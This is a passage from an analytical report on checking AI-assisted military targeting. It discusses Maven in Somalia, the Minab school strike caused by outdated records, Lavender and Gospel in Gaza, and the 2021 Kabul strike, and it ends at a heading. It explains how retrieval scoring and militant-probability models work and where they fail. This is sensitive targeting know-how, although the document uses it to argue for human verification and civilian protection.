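NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives the timing of the strike on the van, though it does not mention AI. The details come from a confidential Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain. At 11.26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just engaged combatants. The van turned towards the compound, where American soldiers were 344 metres ahead. It drove 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that at only 15 miles an hour the driver had two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. The aircraft then hit the van, and American forces fired again at the men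 as they fled.

The US military maintains that the men were enemy combatants who ignored the warning shots. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van "displayed hostile intent". A pilot reported secondary explosions and took them as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon said in its report that it could not establish what had exploded. Central Command told NPR it had not ordered a formal investigation because it had found the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible". The Pentagon later opened a second review but has not released the results.

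If Manson's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle that people had missed. The troops themselves judged, in the dark, that the van was a threat, based on where it was going and its failure to stop. Larry Lewis, whose work on civilian harm Devitt uses, told NPR that he would call this misidentification. The detection may still have contributed to the deaths by bringing the van to the commander's attention, though soldiers 344 metres up the road might well have noticed it anyway.

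Finding a vehicle sooner makes a strike safer only if the force uses the extra time to check and warn. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and the troops did nothing in that time to turn it back.

### Airwars' figures for Somalia

Shabibi's article, which the British monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, also covers what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars collects military statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and documents journalists have obtained through freedom of information requests (The Intercept, 2020). Its main estimate of civilian deaths includes only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which it rates the reporting as fair. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises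 the comparison, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from its totals.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. AI could have contributed to both, since Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster.

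The higher share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The published ratios imply that civilians were harmed in roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in four.

A change in the rules for strikes is a strong alternative explanation. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2019) reported that the designation also reduced vetting by other agencies. These changes could have led to more strikes, and more harm per strike, without any AI. They also began about eight months before Maven arrived, so the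 "before" period includes strikes under both the strict and the looser rules.

The date Maven arrived also doesn't reliably show when it was used. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, so any strikes from that period count as "after Maven" even though nobody was using it. The strike counts also include some strikes that are only alleged. An analysis on Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' data can lead to mistaken conclusions about trends if used without careful caveats.

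Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's narrower claim, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm in Somalia, is fair. But the figures are not good evidence that AI increased harm, because they don't separate the effects of AI and the new rules.

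To separate the two, researchers would need a record of AI use for each strike, so they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. The military may not have such records. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, on a night when US forces hit more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played a part, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

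US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, has long disputed the number of civilian deaths. In early 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018, according to Somaliland Current. Its commander, General Stephen Townsend, said later that year that he had never seen "more pain-staking efforts to strike with precision", according to Garowe Online's *US military admits civilian casualties during Somalia airstrikes*. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 5 deaths confirmed by the United States since 2007 and estimates the total at 91 to 167. The Intercept's November article included no Pentagon response, but a Palantir spokesperson told its reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

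Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

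## Checking what AI retrieves from databases and documents

An analyst who sees a new wall in an image will usually look up what the site is. In the remembering role, software does this search and may summarise the results in a few sentences. The operator has to check that the answer matches the records and that the records are still accurate. An outdated record seems to have been a major reason an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

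### How software finds a record

An ordinary database search compares recorded values with the search conditions, so an empty result shows only that no entry met those conditions. An officer planning the strike on the workshop might search for every no-strike entry within 50 metres. If the clinic's back wall is 20 metres from the workshop but its entry gives the position of its front gate, which is 60 metres away, the search returns nothing.

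A language model that answers questions about documents usually works in two stages. Software first splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and scores each passage against it:

similarity = sum of (question number × matching passage number) ÷ (length of question list × length of passage list)

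The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A score near 1 means the passage closely matches the question, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software gives the few highest-scoring passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them.

The formula does not include dates. Suppose an analyst asks what military use the workshop has had. A 2016 report that an armed group stored weapons there scores 0.82. A 2024 note that a new owner sells irrigation pipes from the building scores 0.61, because it does not mention military use. If enough other reports about weapons in the district score higher than the note, the model never receives it. The model's answer can then match every passage it received and still be wrong about the building.

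Developers can make old passages count for less:

adjusted score = similarity × 0.5^(age in years ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of three years, the old report's score drops to 0.08 in 2026 and the newer note's to 0.38, so the note now ranks first. But the same discount would also push down a ten-year-old rule that is still in force, or the entry for a hospital that has not moved since 1990, so each kind of document needs its own half-life. A simpler precaution is for the analyst to also ask what evidence there is that civilians use the building.

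The language model can add errors when it writes the answer. It may cite a real document for a claim the document does not contain, or leave out a qualification. Opening the cited passage and reading the page on either side of it will catch most of these errors. How often they occur depends on the model, and the Pentagon no longer relies on just one. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and some whose weights anyone can download. He said that people who build applications choose among them. A force should repeat its tests whenever someone switches models, because results from one model are a poor guide to another's accuracy.

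### Rules and precedents

A force has standing rules of engagement, rules for a particular operation, and amendments to them. A search may return a paragraph of the standing rules that seems complete even though an amendment narrowed it last week. It may also return a permission without its exception if the exception is on the next page and the software stored the two as separate passages. An officer who needs to know whether a strike is allowed should have the full current text open and a lawyer available to answer questions about it.

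Precedents are harder to use than rules. If software finds that a commander approved a strike in Somalia on similar evidence in 2018, after the rules there had loosened, that approval is a poor guide for an officer working under a stricter standard. The file may also record the approval without recording what the building turned out to be. Even a hundred approvals to strike suspected rocket workshops would show only what commanders had been willing to strike, not whether the workshops made rockets.

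### Finding the record behind the answer

The operator first checks the original record, because a summary doesn't show what it left out. The operator then checks the record's date, but there may be more than one. A database entry last edited in 2025 may copy a 2019 report, which may describe a 2013 photograph of a building. The operator needs the 2013 date, because that is when someone last observed the building, but the screen is likely to show 2025.

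A record's reliability depends on how its author knew what it reports. An analyst who watched rockets leave the workshop had better evidence than one who inferred this from an informant's remark. If the author is still in service, a short phone call may settle questions that further reading would not.

Next, the operator should find out what has changed. The best method is to compare the image the record is based on with a current one, looking for new walls, gates, vehicles and patterns of use. Public maps and local news can help, particularly with schools and clinics, which have reason to advertise where they are.

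The operator also needs to know which databases the software did not search. Maven draws on many data sources, but it won't show a correction from a source that isn't connected to it. Staff who can't name any source that was left out probably haven't asked about omissions. A well-designed tool would list the sources it searched and the relevant ones it couldn't reach, so that someone with access could search those separately.

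| Record | How it goes out of date | What the operator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier target file | The building changes owner, use or boundary | The date of the last observation, and a current image to set beside the old one |
| No-strike entry | A protected place opens, moves or closes | The master list, searched widely enough to cover whole buildings and their grounds |
| Rule of engagement | A later order amends or replaces it | The full current text, with amendments and exceptions |
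| Precedent | The rules or the facts are no longer the same | The rules in force at the time, and what the strike actually hit |

### Why an old record looks new

A modern display hides the age of information, which a paper file from 2013 would show through a faded photograph, an old form and the name of an officer who has since retired. The display marks a site last examined in 2013 with the same symbol as one examined yesterday, and puts both on a current map beside live drone video. The coordinates are still precise to the metre, but they do not show what the building is for. A language model can make the problem worse by shortening "assessed in 2013 as a naval facility" to "a naval facility".

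Most old records are still right, which makes the wrong ones harder to catch. If a fixed share of buildings changes use each year, the share of records that remain correct is:

share still correct = (1 − yearly rate of change)^years since the last observation

If one building in a hundred changes use each year, about 90 per cent of ten-year-old records are still correct. An officer who spot-checks five of them has a better than even chance of finding no error, even though a list of 1,000 such targets would contain about 96 buildings whose use has changed. Nobody knows the true rate for military sites, and it probably differs a lot between a missile silo and an office block on the edge of a base.

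### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported that by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. They also reported that a satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

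In 2019, at least one American analyst used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

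That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem extended beyond Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

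According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence and separate entrance were in place, so its age cannot fully explain the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* offers the likely explanation that reviewers who did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. A wall inside a base looks ordinary unless the analyst knows that it is new and asks who wanted it there.

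Commanders had a second chance to catch the error. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a later CNN report by Cohen, says that databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources told CNN the reason was "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings should have prompted someone to look at the site again, even though they did not reveal that the building was a school, as the analyst's note might have done. A current image would have shown the fence and perhaps the children.

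It is unclear whether anyone vetted the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, but nobody has established whether the school was among them.

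Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's sources. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February, during classes.

Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike range from 156 to 182. In March, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited Iranian officials as saying at least 165 civilians died, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. Some other reports give 168 as the total, perhaps mistaking the number of children for the number of dead. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers,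 seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. This count is the easiest to check because it is the most detailed, but like most of the others it comes from Iranian authorities. Many reports call the place a girls' school, though 73 of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys.

### The unpublished investigation

President Trump first suggested that Iran itself had hit the school. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Cohen's sources said that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the damage assessment had pointed to the United States.

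A third stage normally follows a strike of this importance. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered this review. A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it and that the two could not run together. Another source said they could have. The general submitted findings in April, and the official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

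In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators added a clause to a draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

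In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the school was "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", Crust News reports. The State Department called the UN report not credible. The mission treated keeping records current as part of a force's duty to verify targets before it attacks.

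### What is known about AI's part

American forces used Maven in the campaign, including to find the unit best placed to strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, so the Minab target likely passed through it at some point. But "supported" could mean that software recommended the building, or only that it matched a missile to coordinates that people had already chosen.

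Investigators examined whether Maven or other automated tools could have contributed to the error, according to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster. Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished findings attribute the error to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI played a part, but the public can't read the findings, and "overreliance" is vague. Staff may have accepted a recommendation from the software without opening the record behind it, in which case the remedy is to make people open the record. Or they may have assumed that a platform with so many data sources had already cross-checked the record, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned that officers might. The remedy would then be to show them which checks the software has and has not made.

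No published evidence shows that an AI system proposed the school as a target, or that a language model summarised its file. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sankar denies that AI picks targets. Even if those reports are right, a system that suggests targets by ranking entries in an existing database would have repeated the mistake already in the entry.

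Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because an officer can make a human error by relying too much on software, such as by trusting a screen without checking the information's age. Congress has not resolved the question. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in selecting targets, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough detail to say whether a person always approves strikes, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

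### Whether AI catches old errors or spreads them

The stray note, the bypassed warnings and everything else needed to explain the strike could have happened without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Hegseth had since drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

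Software could plausibly have caught this error. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Public information already showed a school at the site. A public map would also provide an independent check, because its labels do not come from the military's target database.

Comparing targets with public maps would add only a modest amount of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and the comparison catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. That would produce 16 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, which analysts could review in 19 hours at ten minutes each. The comparison would miss four civilian sites, perhaps because they were not on any public map, and an enemy could try to protect a headquarters by labelling it a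 school. Neither problem is a good reason to leave the comparison out.

The commanders at Minab already had warnings, and they might have bypassed a flag from new software for the same reason they bypassed those. A hold would have worked better. It keeps a target off the approved list until a named person has looked at a current image and recorded what it shows.

The opposite worry is that AI makes planning so fast that old errors affect more missile strikes before anyone questions them. Larry Lewis, whose studies of civilian harm Devitt draws on, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis said AI can speed up these errors if it only copies what militaries already do. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, added that a single design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of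 the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, the time spent on each strike fell from four person-hours to about 14 seconds. These are a vendor's round numbers, and they cover planning, not verifying what a building is. Still, spending 14 seconds on a strike instead of four hours leaves a planner almost no chance to notice something odd about the site.

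Faster planning can still leave time for checking. Re-examining 1,000 old records for half an hour each would take 500 hours, about an eighth of the time AI saved, going by Sankar's figures. The United States chose when to start the war, so its commanders could have spent those hours before the first strike. If CNN's sources are right about expediency, the commanders chose speed instead. The tempo argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of how commanders used the time, and it would apply to any tool that made planning faster.

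Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and says militaries rarely ask for AI tools that prevent civilian harm. After Minab, software could have searched the target database for other buildings that had old imagery and were marked as a school or clinic on the public map. It is not known whether anyone did this. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

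## Checking AI's conclusions about who people are and what they are doing

Software can combine military records about people with phone data, movements, contacts and images to estimate whether someone belongs to an armed group, or to suggest what a group of people is doing. These conclusions are often harder to check than a record about a building. An officer who doubts an old record of a naval base can look at recent photographs for signs of civilian use, such as children in the courtyard, but a photograph rarely shows whether a man is a militant.

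### From traces to a score

Suppose a van driver visits the suspected rocket workshop three nights a week. Software first has to work out which records are his by linking a phone number, an address, a face and a name. If it links him to a phone that his brother now uses, the brother's calls go into the driver's file. The software then turns the file into features, such as how many phones he has used this year and how often he calls a known militant. Analysts call his regular movements and contacts his pattern of life. Finally, a model compares his features with those of known militants and gives him a score.

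Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who wrote a paper on Israel's Lavender system with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, describes its version of this last step in *‘Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system’* (2026). He calls it positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary model learns from confirmed examples of both groups it has to tell apart. An army may have a list of confirmed militants but no list of confirmed civilians, so developers leave everyone else unlabelled, including the militants they don't know about. The model learns how likely someone with certain features is to be on the confirmed list. A standard correction then gives the figure the army wants:

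chance of being a militant = chance of being on the confirmed list ÷ share of all militants who are on that list

Suppose the army has confirmed 5,000 of 25,000 militants, or one in five. If the driver's features give him a 10 per cent chance of being on the list of confirmed militants, they give him a 50 per cent chance of being a militant. If there are really only 12,500 militants, the army has confirmed two in five, and the same features give him only a 25 per cent chance of being one.

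The correction also assumes that the listed militants are typical of the rest. An Israeli officer who used Lavender said Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. If the listed militants were mostly senior, a model trained on them would give higher scores to people who live like commanders. The army has not published how it calculates the scores, so outsiders cannot assume that a score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance that someone is a militant.

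### Why a score is hard to check

Whether someone is a member of an armed group depends partly on how membership is defined. One Israeli source asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group without a salary, or if he has left it. In its 2009 legal guidance, the Red Cross counts only people whose continuing function is to take part in fighting. Other lawyers and armed forces use broader definitions. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about the driver but disagree about whether he is a lawful target.

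Several traces may also have the same cause. Suppose 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is a militant are about 1 to 76. Moving house often, changing phones and joining new chat groups are each, say, three times as common among militants as among other people. If the three traces are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 26 per cent. But a family that loses its home to a bomb may move, buy a new phone and join a group for displaced neighbours in the same week. The three traces then count as one, and the probability is only 4 per cent. If bombing has forced nearly everyone to move, moving house is no longer evidence that someone is a militant.

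A convincing story makes these problems harder to notice. Once an analyst reads that the driver "supplies a rocket cell at night", every visit seems to confirm it. A language model can write such a story from any set of traces, or an innocent one just as easily.

### Looking for the innocent explanation

The check starts with a list of every record behind the conclusion, with each record's date and source. If the software shows only a score, the analyst should ask which features raised it. If nobody knows, the score is at most a reason to investigate.

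The analyst then traces each record to its origin. An intercepted call about the driver, an informant who heard about the same call, and a database entry based on the informant's report count as only one source. Israeli analysts once had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald in December 2024.

Next, the analyst writes down the best innocent explanation, in enough detail that evidence could disprove it. "He may be a civilian" is too vague to test. If the explanation is that he delivers irrigation pipes and his cousin owns the workshop, the analyst can check for other customers, a stock of pipes and calls between them on family occasions. A colleague who did not propose the target will probably write a better explanation than the person who did.

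The last step is to look for evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. As with a detector's flag, the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the driver is a militant than if the innocent explanation is true. Calls to the workshop's owner have a strength near 1, because a rocket maker and a pipe supplier would both make them. If the driver comes only on nights before rocket attacks, the strength might be 10. If he also stops at a dozen farms, the strength of that evidence might be one fifth. The stops lower the odds that he is a militant but don't rule it out, because a militant can have a delivery job too.

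| Trace | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| In a chat group with a known militant | A family, street or work group | What the group discusses, and whether the two men ever talk directly |
| Changes phones often | Loss, theft or a shared handset | Whether neighbours change phones as often |
| Changes address often | Flight from bombing | Whether the moves match evacuation orders |
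| Uses a militant's phone | A gift or a second-hand sale | A change of voice, contacts and habits on one date |
| Visits a suspect building at night | Deliveries or a night shift | Where else he goes, and what he carries |

The check has failed if the analyst cannot name an observation that would have changed the conclusion.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published with Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said that before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and only after a long check of the evidence against each one. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. Four of the officers said the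 AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. A senior officer, identified as B., said he had "zero added value as a human". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, because the military wings have no women.

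The officers also said Lavender's usual mistakes were flagging police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared an operative's name and nickname. B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. Checking for a male voice would not catch these errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team's examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, which would make the model more likely to flag people who communicate as civilians do.

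B. said commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The accounts are less clear about how long this lasted. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Approval to adopt the lists reportedly came only around then, and another source said that a few weeks later the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems. The testimony therefore doesn't establish how many people the army attacked because of Lavender.

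### The army's reply

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the army said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

In a fuller account, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. The account also says that neither Lavender nor Gospel, a system that suggests buildings and other objects as targets, may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF updated the account in October 2026 and still rejects as "completely false" the claims that these systems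 select targets autonomously and that the army uses them to strike unlawfully.

The first of those denials disputes a stronger claim than the officers made. They said people approved the strikes but barely checked them. The IDF's account mostly describes its rules, and officers under pressure can break rules or get permission to relax them. A ban on using software as the "sole basis" is also weak on its own, because a male voice on the phone could count as a second basis. The requirement that analysts independently examine the evidence is much stronger, but the officers say the army dropped it.

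The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with its own earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of data science and AI in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He did not name the system. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people make the final decision.

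### Later reporting

The Washington Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts. The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds. Three of its sources said Lavender scores how likely a person is to be a militant, which contradicts the army's claim that it is only a database.

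They also reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, then cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

In a footnote citing the Post's Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", which goes too far. The longer reviews are evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule, but checking only that a target was male is close to what B. described. The two investigations are best read as showing that the amount of checking varied widely between units and weeks, and that some people were hardly checked at all.

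According to the Post's sources, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish the software's findings from those of human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who does not know that two reports come from the same algorithm may treat them as independent sources.

Sight and Sound's *NAZA* reports that Abraham and Rachel Szor's 2026 documentary of the same name draws on interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders. Mottram's *NAZA review* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the film "false, misleading, and biased" and that the army issued a ten-page response. Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but the same journalist led both projects and some witnesses may appear in both, so the Post's separate interviews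 are especially valuable. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

### What the reported numbers imply

If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on its list when the list was longest, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. This figure does not measure how many people were attacked.

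The true number of errors could be quite different. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means that roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people could have been wrongly marked. The staff also reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries as well as an armed wing, so some of the "correct" cases may have been civilian employees. The error rate also applies only to the threshold they tested. If 20,000 people were above that threshold and a lower one added 17,000 more, of whom only 70 per cent were militants, a total of 7,100 people would be wrongly marked.

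The table shows how long it would take to review all 37,000. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's targeting centre, and the last column divides the work equally among them.

| Time per person | Total hours | Hours for each of 300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

One officer defended the short checks by saying that "there is no time to incriminate every target" in war. The table suggests there was time for half-hour checks, which would have taken 300 people about eight working days. Not all 300 were analysts, and they also had buildings to review, but 100 analysts could have finished in under five weeks. The army could also have put fewer people on the list.

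If spending half an hour checking each person had caught only half of the errors, it would have taken 1,850 people off the list and required ten hours of analysts' time for each person removed. Checking only that the target was male could remove as many people only if half of those wrongly marked were women, and it would still miss the 1,850 men.

### Gospel and the buildings people live in

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. According to the Post, it combines the results of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that Gospel generated 100 a day. The army announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

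Some of AI's suggestions are relatively easy to check. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits, and a former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst can look at the photograph, compare it with earlier ones and consider whether a farmer might have put up the same fabric for shade.

Gospel also reportedly recommended private homes where suspected militants lived. Such a recommendation is sound only if the resident has been correctly identified as a militant. If Lavender has confused a militant with the brother who now has his phone, an analyst who checks only the coordinates of the brother's house will not discover the mistake, even with a perfect image of the house.

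As with Lavender, the dispute is about how carefully people checked the suggestions. The IDF requires the analyst to examine each suggestion independently, using its original sources and others where relevant. Nadibaidze and colleagues compare the army's statements with testimony that staff went through a checklist and had "no time to delve deep into the target". The same source said the army judged staff by how many targets they produced. An analyst judged this way has a reason not to look for an innocent explanation, since finding one lowers the count.

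Language software makes errors that maps and photographs would not reveal. An internal Israeli audit found that some systems misinterpreted Arabic slang. Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Only someone who knows the dialect and reads the whole conversation can check which meaning was intended.

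### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People make the same kind of mistake without AI. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces had intelligence suggesting another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, the kind of car Ahmadi drove.

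American forces followed him for about eight hours. They linked one of his stops to Islamic State, and when they saw men load containers into the car, they thought the containers held explosives. The New York Times later used security-camera footage from his office to show that he and his colleagues had filled containers with water for him to take home. On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a tragic mistake.

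The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, but he found confirmation bias, which is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's assumptions. Searching for an innocent explanation serves much the same purpose. White Corollas were very common in Kabul, so the car was weak evidence. The containers could have held either explosives or water. Finding out who occupied Ahmadi's office would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, and footage from the office's cameras eventually helped to do so.

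Watching one man for eight hours did not prevent the error, so spending half an hour on Lavender's own records might not have caught its mistakes either. Reviewers need to spend the extra time on evidence that could prove the conclusion wrong.

### What to compare AI with

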